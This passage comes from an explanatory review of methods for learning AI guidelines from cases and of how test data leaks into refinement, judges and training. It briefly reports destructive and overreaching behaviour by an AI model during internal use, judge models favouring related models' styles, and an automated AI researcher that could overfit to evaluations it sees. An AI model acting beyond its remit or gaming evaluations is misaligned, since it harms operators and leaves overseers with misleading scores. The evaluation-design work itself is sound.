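The two-point gain in the first row is just one test pair. The five-point gain in the second row is more convincing because it is 25 pairs out of 500, but the researchers had removed the pairs with similar ratings, where a rule is harder to infer. On ordinary pairs, neither revision made any difference, and the learned constitutions beat the irrelevant one by only about four points. Most of their 61 per cent score therefore does not come from the content of the principles. Without the irrelevant constitution as a control, a reader would probably compare 61 per cent with the 50 per cent expected from guessing and attribute the whole 11-point difference to the principles.

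Another change added the quality ratings to the prompt that generates the principles. With the first revision, this raised agreement on the second collection from 73.8 to 76.8 per cent, slightly more than the regrouping procedure achieved. More information about each case may help as much as a better algorithm. Other researchers have also looked for richer explanations. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) collects competing explanations from a debate between personas, and *Beyond Preferences* (2026) bases principles on people's reasons and values.

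### Multi-Agent Constitution Learning

*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewords its rules. In its main task, which is not an ethical one, a language model marks private information in legal, healthcare or financial documents, and the rules describe what counts as private. Under one rule learned for legal documents, the model should mark specific dates connected with personal events such as births and deaths, but not general references to time.

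The researchers took 192 documents from each field and divided them into 160 for refinement, 16 for validation and 16 for testing. The method begins with an empty constitution and works through the refinement documents eight at a time:

1. An annotator model marks the private phrases in the eight documents. A program compares them with the recorded ones.
2. A second model reads the phrases that the annotator missed or wrongly marked, and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
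3. For an addition or an edit, another model writes the new wording.
4. The annotator marks the same eight documents under the changed constitution. If its score has risen, the change stays. If not, the program tries again with more randomness in the models' output, and after a fixed number of failures it keeps the old constitution.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked phrases that really are private) with recall (the share of private phrases that the annotator marked):

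F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program goes through the 160 documents three times, which makes 60 batches. After every five batches, it scores the current constitution on the validation documents, and at the end it returns the version that scored best.

The fourth step is the weak point, because the program tests a change on the same documents that prompted it before accepting it. The patched rule about confidences would have passed this check. The validation documents are the first chance to catch such a rule.

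Retrying makes the program more likely to accept a useless change. The annotator's output is partly random, so its score varies somewhat even when the rules don't change. If the program allows three attempts and none of the proposed changes makes a real difference, the old score and the three new ones are four draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the old score will be the highest only one time in four, so the program will accept a useless change three times out of four.

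Thareja and colleagues took some precautions against rules that fit only the documents they were learned from. The prompt for new rules describes the errors as partial evidence, limits the length of a rule, and forbids copying private phrases into it. A legal document also has 58 private phrases on average, so a batch provides several hundred small judgements, while eight dilemmas with one answer each would provide only eight. A developer who used this loop on dilemmas would need much larger batches for the same protection against chance.

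It is unclear which data the software uses to decide whether to accept a change. The paper's pseudocode uses the refinement batch, but on the package's PyPI page, *MAC*, the developers say that every change is tested on a held-out validation batch, so the constitution "only ever improves". Testing on separate documents is a better way to catch a rule that fits one batch too closely. But if the same few validation documents are used to test every change, the constitution can gradually adapt to them as well, and the promised improvement is certain only for the score on those documents.

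With the largest of three models, the learned rules reached an F1 of 67 on the legal test documents, 46 on the financial ones and 27 on the healthcare ones. The better of two rival methods for writing prompts automatically reached 50, 29 and 21. But in another experiment with what seems to be the same set-up, Thareja and colleagues report a healthcare score of 16 for the learned rules. The gap between the two healthcare scores is larger than the learned rules' lead over the rival method. The legal result is more reliable, because the second experiment gave 72 to 73.

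In the second experiment, the healthcare score rose from 16 to 50 when the researchers added the five most similar refinement documents to the prompt, with their private phrases marked. The documents evidently contained much useful information that the rules left out. A low test score can therefore result from guidelines that are too general or too few to capture what the cases have in common, as well as from overfitting.

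### C3AI

Kyrychenko and colleagues used principles written by people and tested whether a small selection would work as well as a long list. They started with the 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution that they had used in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. A language model rephrased each one in the form "Choose the response that...", and the researchers corrected the wording where necessary. Wording can matter. Among the 185 principles they had tested as text, positively phrased ones had 27 per cent higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively phrased ones.

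To choose among the 58 principles, the researchers used exploratory graph analysis, a technique psychologists use to find groups of related questions in a questionnaire. Here the principles serve as the questions, and conversations serve as the respondents. The researchers used 300 conversations about harmlessness that were kept out of fine-tuning. For each conversation and each principle, a judge model picked one of two answers. Principles that often lead to the same picks are strongly correlated, and the analysis connects them in a graph and looks for clusters.

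The researchers kept the fifteen principles that did not largely duplicate another principle, fell into the same cluster when the analysis was repeated on resampled data, and had reasonably strong connections to the rest.

This selection method does not require recorded correct answers, so it cannot overfit to them the way a search for maximum agreement can. However, it does not measure whether a principle leads to good answers. It also left some repetition. Four of the fifteen principles are slightly different wordings of an instruction to choose the response least likely to offend people outside Western or rich industrialized cultures.

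Kyrychenko and colleagues then used 11,230 other conversations to fine-tune one model with all 58 principles and another with the 15. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the 15-principle model scored 0.68, the 58-principle model 0.58, and the baseline 0.45. On requests for help with harmful activities, the two fine-tuned models scored 0.69 and 0.70, and the baseline scored 0.49. The two fine-tuned models also had similar scores for general knowledge and mathematics.

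The list of 15 principles worked about as well as the list of 58, and better against jailbreaks. This doesn't show that graph analysis is a good way to choose principles, because the researchers did not train a model on 15 principles picked at random. If a random selection had done equally well, that would show the model needed fewer than 58.

The 300 prompts in the earlier test of individual principles came from the same harmlessness collection. The paper states that the 300 conversations used for selection were not used in fine-tuning, but not whether they overlap with these test prompts, so they may not be independent of the test. An overlap would matter less than usual because the selection does not depend on recorded answers, and it would not affect the jailbreak results, which come from a different benchmark.

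### Which data each step uses

| Step | Inverse Constitutional AI | Multi-Agent Constitution Learning | C3AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | A language model explains single refinement pairs (65 or 324 in the AlpacaEval runs). | Language models write rules from errors on batches of eight refinement documents (160 in all). | People write the principles without using the cases. |
| Correcting | None; the algorithm only discards principles. | Language models add, edit and remove rules; in the paper's pseudocode, the same batch decides whether a change stays. | A language model and the researchers standardize the wording without using the cases. |
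| Selecting | Votes on the same refinement pairs decide which principles stay. | The score on 16 validation documents decides which version of the constitution to keep. | Graph analysis of 300 conversations outside the fine-tuning data picks 15 of 58 principles. |
| Testing | A judge model applies the constitution to 65 or 324 other pairs. | The annotator applies the constitution to 16 other documents. | Fine-tuned models answer 300 test prompts and take separate safety, knowledge and mathematics tests. |

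## How can the test cases leak into the refinement?

All three procedures set test cases aside, but keeping them in a separate file is not enough to prevent leakage. Leakage happens when information about the test set reaches the guidelines, or the people and models refining them. Some leaks leave matching text that a program can find, but others, such as a researcher's memory of a failed test case, do not.

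### Copies and paraphrases

The simplest leak is a case that appears in both the refinement set and the test set. Developers usually look for copies with n-gram matching, which flags a refinement case and a test case if they share a run of n consecutive words, for example 13. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a character-based variant that takes 50-character stretches of a test item, moving along one word at a time, and calculates what share of them occur in the training text.

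MinHash looks for texts that have much of their material in common, even if they share no long run. It breaks each text into a set of short pieces, such as single words or groups of a few words, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

Jaccard similarity = number of pieces in both texts / number of pieces in at least one of them

The program avoids comparing whole sets by using hash functions, which turn each piece of a text into a number. For each function, it keeps only the text's smallest number. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so if they match under 96 of 128 hash functions, their estimated similarity is 0.75.

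In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 210,000 preference samples for training language models in the humanities and social sciences, and tested the trained models on 17 benchmarks. To check for leakage, they compared their generated prompts with the questions from nine of the benchmarks, one for each ability they were testing. They searched for shared 13-grams and, using 128 hash functions, for pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. Both searches found an overlap of 0.00 per cent on all nine benchmarks.

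Peng and colleagues write that this keeps out paraphrases of test items as well as the items themselves, but neither search can establish that. Suppose the first of these dilemmas is in the refinement set and the second is in the test set:

> A colleague who operates a crane tells you in confidence that she has begun to have blackouts. Do you inform the site manager?

> Your workmate hoists steel beams over a building site all day. He swears you to secrecy, then admits that he keeps passing out. Should you tell his boss?

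The two texts share no two consecutive words, so a search for shared 13-grams finds nothing. They have 5 of 45 distinct words in common ("a", "site", "that", "to" and "you"), for a Jaccard similarity of 0.11. Yet a guideline corrected to give the right result on the first text will almost certainly give the right result on the second.

Even a crude copy can escape the 13-gram search. The first dilemma has 23 words and "she" is the twelfth, so changing it to "he" leaves only 11 consecutive matching words on either side. MinHash would catch this copy if the pieces were single words, because the two versions share 20 of their 22 distinct words. With five-word pieces, the similarity falls to 0.58 and the copy would go undetected.

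Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used it to search the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for the texts closest in meaning to each of several hundred programming problems. A judge model then decided which texts were semantic duplicates, meaning roughly that anyone who could solve one could solve the other. When the researchers ran the standard checks on the confirmed duplicates, matching 13-grams removed 6.1 per cent of them for one benchmark and 0.1 per cent for another. All the checks combined removed 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. Finding no matches with these checks is therefore weak evidence that there are no paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that tolerates substituted words, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this search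 flagged.

The method needs the judge model because embedding similarity alone doesn't reliably identify duplicates. Only 60 to 85 per cent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. In the harder benchmark, the closest match was a duplicate for 28 per cent of the problems, but 76 per cent had a duplicate somewhere in the top 100 matches from each training dataset.

Collections of dilemmas are usually small enough for a more thorough search. With 200 refinement cases and 50 test cases there are 10,000 pairs, so a judge model can check every pair and a person can then read the most likely duplicates. Both cases in a duplicate pair should go on the same side of the split. The developer needs a narrower definition of a duplicate than the one for programming problems, because a good guideline ought to settle many different dilemmas for the same reason. If every such pair counted as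 duplicates, there would be nothing left to test. "The same facts and the same conflict in other words" is a more workable definition, though it leaves open how to handle less similar cases, such as scenario families that a random split has divided.

### Test cases in a model's training data

The language models that propose and apply the guidelines may have been trained on the test cases, perhaps along with people's verdicts. A judge model that has memorised a verdict can return it regardless of the guidelines. A model that proposes guidelines might also favour a rule because the rule suits cases in its training data, though this would be harder to detect.

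Such overlaps exist in data used to train models to behave well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several, including one between the preference dataset UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and one between WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and safety evaluations. Filtering web pages for quality can increase the share of leaked test items in training data. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark documents into about 100,000 web pages and ranked them all with several quality filters. Filters that make training more efficient tended to rank the benchmark documents near the top. If a developer keeps only the top 5 per cent of pages under one popular filter, a leaked test item becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training data.

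A model may have seen moral dilemmas from public forums during training. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues reworded the posts they used and chose ones written after the training cut-off of the GPT models they tested. Models trained later may still have seen those posts. The check on the rewording also tested only whether a text seemed to come from the forum, not whether a model could recall the particular quarrel and its verdict.

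Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much this kind of exposure can raise a score. They divided MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves of 125 puzzles and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, as much as on the half used for training. In a more realistic experiment, 500 reworded puzzles made up 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the puzzles. For one model, part of this difference arose because the version trained without the puzzles got worse during training. The puzzles have definite answers, so the effect on dilemmas may be larger or smaller. But the results suggest that deleting the test items a model has seen would not remove all of its advantage.

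Exposure to test items need not change a model's answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes memorization, where a model has stored an item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. The paper also describes a statistical test for exposure, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to shuffled orders. The test works without access to the training data, but it misses paraphrases and items that entered the data one at a time. Such access is rare. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that only 9 of 30 language models had enough published information for outsiders to judge the overlap.

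A developer can at least score the judge model without any guidelines. If the judge has memorized the verdicts, that score will be high too, so the gain from adding the guidelines is less misleading than the total score. Flipping the labels, as in the AlpacaEval experiment, is a stronger check because memorized verdicts then lower the judge's score. Neither method corrects for what the proposing model has memorized. A judge that can search the web may also find the test cases during the evaluation, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination.

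Test authors can help keep published cases out of future training data by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and exclude the test files. Anthropic used such strings to exclude public alignment tests from the training data of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The method depends on every developer filtering and on every copy of the test keeping the string. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string from a well-known benchmark. This doesn't prove that they were trained on its questions, since the string also appears in discussions of the benchmark. Google instead filters out the text of test questions, which catches copies that have lost their string but requires knowing which questions to look for. Developers have no reason not to use both methods.

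Private test sets avoid publication, but testing a company's model through its ordinary interface still sends the company every prompt. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a way around this by testing Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The model and the prompts both went into a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory. Each side first checked a signed fingerprint of the software running there, and only summary scores came out. Both sides must still trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to collude. A developer who only needs a judge model can more simply run an openly available one on their own computers.

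Rewriting old test items is another common remedy, but it can make their answers wrong. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a question about whether two people had done something clearly wrong, one by leaving a clothes iron on in a hotel room and the other by abandoning his family. An automatic rewrite turned it into a multiple-choice question about the philosophical definition of moral wrong, and human experts rejected the answer the model supplied. Anyone who rewrites a dilemma should therefore have people judge the new version.

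### One model family in several roles

Even with entirely new test cases, a grader can favour a model because of where its training data came from. In many projects, models from one family write the dilemmas, answer them and grade the results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. They distinguish three relationships:

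- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further fine-tuning or training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. They used two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B.

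The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Let WR(i, j) be student i's win rate when model j judges, and AVG(i) the average of student i's win rates under the two judges. Then:

leakage score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i)) / AVG(i) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j)) / AVG(j)]

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 per cent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave it 36.8 per cent. The average is 45.95, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 per cent above it. Gemini's student won 63.2 per cent of the time with Gemini as judge and 44.9 per cent with GPT-4o, which puts Gemini's figure 16.9 per cent above the average. The leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4 per cent. Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

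| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. The score cannot show which judge causes an effect, because it uses the average of the two judges as its neutral baseline. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the answers to 100 questions, and found the strongest bias in Gemini and the weakest in Llama.

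With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent when the judge and generator were the same model, 19–22 per cent for inheritance, 8.9 per cent when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they came from different series in the same family. The training method mattered at least as much. The score was 5.2 per cent when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and −2.7 per cent when the student was given four of their answers in its prompt and was not fine-tuned. This last result is mildly encouraging for guidelines that stay in a prompt, although example answers are not the same as written rules.

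The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82 per cent of the time. Much of the difference seems to be style, since the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model raised its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. A judge could pass this common test of self-preference and still favour a familiar style without knowing its source.

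How much of this matters for learned guidelines depends on what the judge does. If it only answers "keep" or "tell", and people supplied the recorded answers, a preference for a certain style cannot raise agreement. If a related model supplied them, the judge may agree because the two models tend to judge cases the same way, with or without the guidelines. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar objection to alignment assessments whose evaluators come largely from one model family. Style also matters when a model grades free-form advice. Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions than on mathematical ones.

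The simplest remedy is to use recorded answers from people and a grader from another company. Where that isn't possible, the grader can be calibrated, but instructions alone don't seem to reduce its bias. In a comparison with human labels, one grader's bias was 17.8 before it was asked to be impartial and 18.3 after. Adjusting its scores with similar cases from a separate set reduced the bias to 7.3. Those cases have to come from outside the test set, or the correction introduces another leak.

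### Cases pasted in as examples

Guidelines often include examples, which can put a case and its answer into the text. An example from the refinement set is harmless to the test unless the test set contains a nearly identical case. Test cases can leak in when someone picks examples from the whole collection, or keeps the old guidelines after dividing the cases again. Suppose a guideline includes the line "For example, tell the site manager if a crane operator is having blackouts." If a new random split puts the crane operator case in the test set, the judge model can look up the answer in the guideline.

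Examples can account for a large part of a score, as the five marked healthcare documents did in the experiment on private information. Those documents came legitimately from the refinement set, but test cases in the same place could presumably account for at least as much of the score.

This leak is fairly easy to find because guidelines are short. A program can compare every test case with the whole text, using runs of about eight words instead of 13, and an embedding search can look for paraphrases. Canary strings can help too. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, attaches a 28-character string to every private item. Its detector looks for the exact string and then for near matches:

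similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed / length of the longer string)

One wrong character out of 28 gives a similarity of 0.96. The detector is meant for text that models produce, but the same search would expose a test item pasted whole into the guidelines. It would miss an item if someone copied only its story. The developer should therefore also finalize the split before anyone writes examples, and score the guidelines with and without those examples.

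### Researchers who read the failures

People can carry information from the test set to the guidelines without copying its text. A developer who read the patched rule's two failures, on the job applicant and the crane operator, would quickly see that the rule could be repaired by limiting the exception about colleagues' work to cases where someone has wronged a colleague, and by dropping the ban on sharing health information when other people are in danger. The rule would then get all twelve dilemmas right, but none of them would still be held out to test it.

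Editing the prompt that generates the dilemmas has a similar effect. If the developer notices that the rule fails on test cases about illness and asks for fifty more dilemmas about illness at work, the refinement set becomes concentrated on the rule's failures in the test. A search for duplicates will find nothing, because the new dilemmas aren't copies of the test cases.

Anthropic describes this risk in its account of training Claude Mythos Preview. It warns against training directly on an evaluation and against "frequent iteration against evaluations" with interventions that leave many choices open. Its safeguard resembles the division into refinement, validation and test sets. Audits and monitoring act as the test set, and researchers do not adjust their fixes against them. When an audit reveals a problem, they build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that as a validation set.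 The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For instance, after early internal use revealed destructive and overreaching behaviour, Anthropic built new training environments that were deliberately unlike its tests and did not repeatedly check them against any evaluation.

Anthropic concludes that the risk of overfitting to its alignment evaluations is low, but acknowledges that audit findings still influence training indirectly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) makes the point more strongly about a later Anthropic assessment: people who know what they will measure are likely to manage it, even if they never train on the test. The division Anthropic describes reduces how much detail passes from the test to the fix, but researchers still know which problem the next audit will test for.

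The researcher may also be an AI system. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public alignment benchmarks. An agent like this can try far more edits than a person, so it should not have access to the final test cases or to the judge's explanations of individual failures.

The same separation works for people. Someone outside the project can hold the test set and return only an overall score, though repeated scores also leak information. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. A dated log of who opened which cases, and of every later change to the guidelines or the generation prompt, lets others judge how independent the final test was. If someone needs to read a failed case to understand it, that case should move to the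 refinement set and be replaced with a new one before the next test.

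## How different should the test cases be from the training cases?

Even after a developer removes copies and paraphrases, the test cases may still closely resemble the refinement cases. For example, a refinement case might concern a crane operator who has blackouts, and a test case might concern a bus driver whose eyesight is failing. The second is not a paraphrase of the first, but guidelines corrected using the first will probably handle the second correctly too. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wants to claim, because a good score supports claims about cases that differ from the refinement cases in the same ways as the test cases did.

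| What the developer holds back | Example for the rule about confidences | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random dilemmas | Any four of the twelve dilemmas | The rule works on more dilemmas from the same source. |
| A scenario family | Every dilemma set in a workplace | The rule works in a kind of situation that played no part in correcting it. |
| A principle | A rule about promises, for a model trained to apply other rules | The model can apply a rule that was not in its training. |
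| A domain or harm category | Dilemmas from a medical clinic | The rule or model works in a field with its own duties and dangers. |
| Human-written dilemmas | Dilemmas that nurses wrote, for a rule refined on generated ones | The score does not depend on the habits of the model that generated the refinement cases. |

These options can't be neatly ranked by how much they differ from the training cases. People can write dilemmas about very familiar situations, and a language model can generate dilemmas about a field that refinement didn't cover.

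### Keeping scenario families together

A random split usually puts members of the same scenario family on both sides. A grouped split keeps each family in one set, as Galatolo and colleagues did when they divided their arguments by scenario. The developer can make one in four steps:

1. Label every case with its family, which may be a template, a seed story, a topic or the call to a model that produced it.
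2. Merge any families that contain near-duplicates of each other's cases.
3. Assign whole families at random to the refinement, validation and test sets.
4. Check that the sets have a similar mix of recorded answers, since a few large families can easily put most of the "tell" cases on one side.

There is some evidence that language models' moral judgements depend heavily on similar training cases. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small, old language model, to sort descriptions of behaviour by the moral concern behind them, such as fairness or authority. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled as authority, although they have almost nothing else in common. For comparison, the researchers also trained BERT to tell positive texts from negative ones, where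 texts with the same label tend to use similar words.

Liu and colleagues found that BERT did much worse on new moral cases than on its training cases, and that the gap was far smaller for positive and negative texts. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy on new cases did not improve for one collection of moral cases and improved only slightly for another, while it kept rising for positive and negative texts. They conclude that a model is likely to get an unseen moral case right only if it has trained on a similar one.

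Disputable labels could also explain the plateau. Many people would call throwing a child out of his own party unkind, without thinking of authority at all. If annotators choose between such labels partly by chance, no amount of data will bring accuracy close to 100 per cent. In a further experiment with two larger models, Liu and colleagues found that the models nearly always judged a test case more like similar training cases than like dissimilar ones. But almost any model that had learned the task would do this. A grouped split tests the conclusion more directly, because it removes cases similar to the test cases from the training data.

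### Twenty scenario types in *Geometry of Values*

*Geometry of Values* tests whether small language models can learn to rank one value above another from examples alone. It uses three pairs of values (honesty and justice, justice and autonomy, and autonomy and honesty) and 20 scenario types, such as family and household, healthcare, and charity. For each pair and scenario type, GPT-4o wrote 200 dilemmas in ten calls of 20 each. The paper divides the resulting 4,000 dilemmas per pair into 3,200 for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing.

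They then fine-tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters to choose the option that served the favoured value, which the prompt did not name. Before training, the models mostly chose whichever option came first. After training, the models got more than 98 per cent of the test dilemmas right.

How much this shows depends on whether the researchers put each scenario type in only one set, which they do not state. The set sizes fit such a grouped split, since 16 types would give exactly 3,200 dilemmas and two types would give 400, but a random split could produce the same sizes. A random split seems more likely, because researchers would normally mention a deliberate precaution like grouping. The metadata they list for the public dataset includes each dilemma's value pair, language and split, but not its scenario type, so anyone who wanted to check would have to work out the types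 from the stories.

Each test dilemma came from a call that also produced 19 others. If the split was random, on average about 15 of those would be in the training set, along with about 159 of the 199 other dilemmas of the same type. The 98 per cent would then show that the models can handle more GPT-4o dilemmas of types they had trained on, but not whether a preference for honesty learned from dilemmas about families and workplaces carries over to hospitals.

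A model might also score highly by relying on how the options are worded. If the honest option usually begins with "Tell" or "Report", a model can learn to choose such options without considering the situation. The researchers shuffled the options, which prevents a model from relying on position but not on wording. They could check whether the models rely on wording by showing them the options without the stories. If accuracy stayed near 98 per cent, the task would require little more than recognizing which option sounds honest.

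Cleaning the data may have made the training and test dilemmas more alike. Spot checks had found swapped labels and options that did not match their intended values, so the researchers had a Gemini model check all 12,000 dilemmas. It proposed edits to 4,055 of them, about a third. Some edits corrected wrong labels, which would have made the test score meaningless. Others reworded a dilemma to make the conflict of values clearer. Because the same model edited both training and test dilemmas, it may have given them the same telltale phrases.

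The researchers did keep translations of test dilemmas out of the training set. They translated every dilemma into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, and used the same split in all five languages. They could do the same with scenario types by training five times and holding back a different four types each time. "Social Media and Online Communities", "Technological and Digital Environments" and "Media and Communications" should stay on the same side of the split, because they probably produced many similar stories.

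A developer can use the same rotation for written guidelines, but each round will produce a different text. The average score then measures how well the procedure for learning guidelines works. The final text still needs its own test on families that weren't used in any round.

### Dilemmas that people wrote

For a second test in *Geometry of Values*, six of the researchers' colleagues wrote 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values. The fine-tuned models scored above 90 per cent on these. This is better evidence than the 98 per cent score, because a model that had only learned GPT-4o's phrasing would probably have done worse.

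The set is small, though. With 20 dilemmas per pair, each one changes the score by five points, and the difference between 98 and 90 per cent is less than two dilemmas. Two annotators reviewed every dilemma, and the researchers revised any that the annotators disagreed on, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. There is also no sign that the subjects were new. The 20 scenario types cover most of ordinary life, so a made-up dilemma will nearly always belong to one of them.

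The result therefore suggests that the models can handle a change of author, but it doesn't show how they would handle a change of subject. The researchers call it preliminary evidence when they discuss limitations. Their conclusion makes the stronger claim that the models "do not rely on surface heuristics", which 60 dilemmas in the same two-option format cannot establish.

### New cases, harder cases and distant cases

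When researchers call test cases "out-of-distribution", they don't always mean that the cases differ systematically from the training cases. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to make decisions according to a chosen ethical theory. Utilitarianism judges actions by their outcomes, deontology by duties, and virtue ethics by the character they express. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, supplied the dataset's answers, which are to kill him under utilitarianism and to spare him under the other two theories.

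An and Du started with 680 scenarios and kept the 171 on which the theories disagree. They used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for evaluation. They call this an out-of-distribution test, but their definition only requires that the two sets share no scenarios, which is true of any ordinary random split. All the scenarios come from one collection, so the test shows whether the model can handle further cases from that collection.

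They measure success with an alignment score. Let s be the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the action that a theory favours. Then:

alignment score for a theory = exp(s for that theory / τ) ÷ sum of exp(s / τ) over all three theories

The constant τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score of 0.586.

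A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 per cent of the time. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 80 per cent of scenarios, the deontological one in 42 per cent and the virtuous one in 38 per cent would also score 0.964. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because two theories often favour the same action.)

These are also the best scores that An and Du saw at any point in training, measured on the 50 evaluation scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse. Selecting the best scores this way makes the evaluation scenarios a validation set, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high, although the selection is unlikely to explain the large utilitarian gain.

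An earlier approach was to make the test harder. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. The researchers avoided ambiguous dilemmas and threw out examples on which annotators disagreed. ETHICS has an ordinary test set of about 20,000 examples and a "Hard Test" of about 18,600. The researchers used adversarial filtering to reduce superficial clues in the test data. Where possible, they included pairs of examples in which a small edit changes the answer. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it.

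A harder test can expose shortcuts, but it doesn't show how a model handles an unfamiliar subject. Such pairs are still useful for testing learned guidelines. A developer could pair the crane operator with a colleague who has blackouts but files invoices. The panel would probably want the colleague's secret kept. The patched rule gives "keep" for both.

### Principles that were not in the training

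Holding back principles makes sense when a developer expects to change the guidelines after training a model. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to follow whatever principles appear in the prompt. A trained model drafts an answer, critiques it against the principles, and revises it if necessary. The researchers collected 157 principles people had proposed for AI systems and randomly assigned 125 to training, 16 to testing and 16 to validation. Each training prompt included a random selection from the 125, so a model could not succeed by learning one fixed list.

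Bell and colleagues compared each trained model with two baselines. The first was the untrained version of the model with the principles in its prompt. The second also received explicit instructions to criticize and revise its answer. In each comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of the two answers better followed the principles. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates among the five models, with a tie counting as half a win.

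| Test | Against principles in the prompt | Against prompted criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out principles | 82.5–94.7% | 66.8–86.9% |
| Medicine | 63.0–90.5% | 59.9–86.3% |
| Finance | 51.5–82.4% | 57.2–80.2% |

The second baseline is the stricter comparison for held-out principles because it separates the benefit of training from the benefit of a second look at the answer. The trained models still did clearly better.

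But principles can also be similar to each other, and a random split can put similar ones in both the training and held-out sets. One held-out principle is that responses should be "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible", and one in training is that they should be "as truthful as possible". Both sets also contain a principle about suiting answers to the user's age. Other held-out principles, such as one about asking for consent before storing information, don't seem closely related to any in training. Scoring those separately would give a better idea of how the models handle a truly new principle.

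A perfect score here would show only that a model follows the principles it receives. If a developer had learned bad principles from the refinement cases, the model would follow those too.

### New domains and harm categories

Bell and colleagues tested the models in medicine and finance, using prompts from those fields and principles from professional codes of ethics, 9 for physicians and 22 for finance professionals. They describe both domains as entirely out of distribution, but medicine is not quite, because one training principle is about handling health information professionally and giving accurate medical advice. This overlap might help explain why the models did better in medicine than in finance, though the much shorter list of medical principles might also be a reason.

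The researchers tested a third domain, law, but left it out of their main results because they did not trust the judge there. With all 53 legal principles, three of the four models won between 47 and 56 per cent of comparisons, about what they would get if training had made no difference. When the researchers cut the list to 12, the win rates of one model fell from just under 50 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. However, in a small number of legal comparisons, human annotators favoured the trained model 84 per cent of the time.

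Bell and colleagues had good reason not to rely on such an erratic judge, but a reader who sees only medicine and finance may overestimate how well the training transfers. The human check also raises some doubt about finance. Across the held-out principles, medicine and finance, the majority of annotators preferred the trained model in 85 per cent of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91 per cent. But in the 15 financial comparisons with prompted criticism and revision, the judge agreed with the majority less than half the time. People still tended to prefer the trained model there, although 15 comparisons are too few to be sure. Developers who move a test to a new field need to check the judge there as well as the model.

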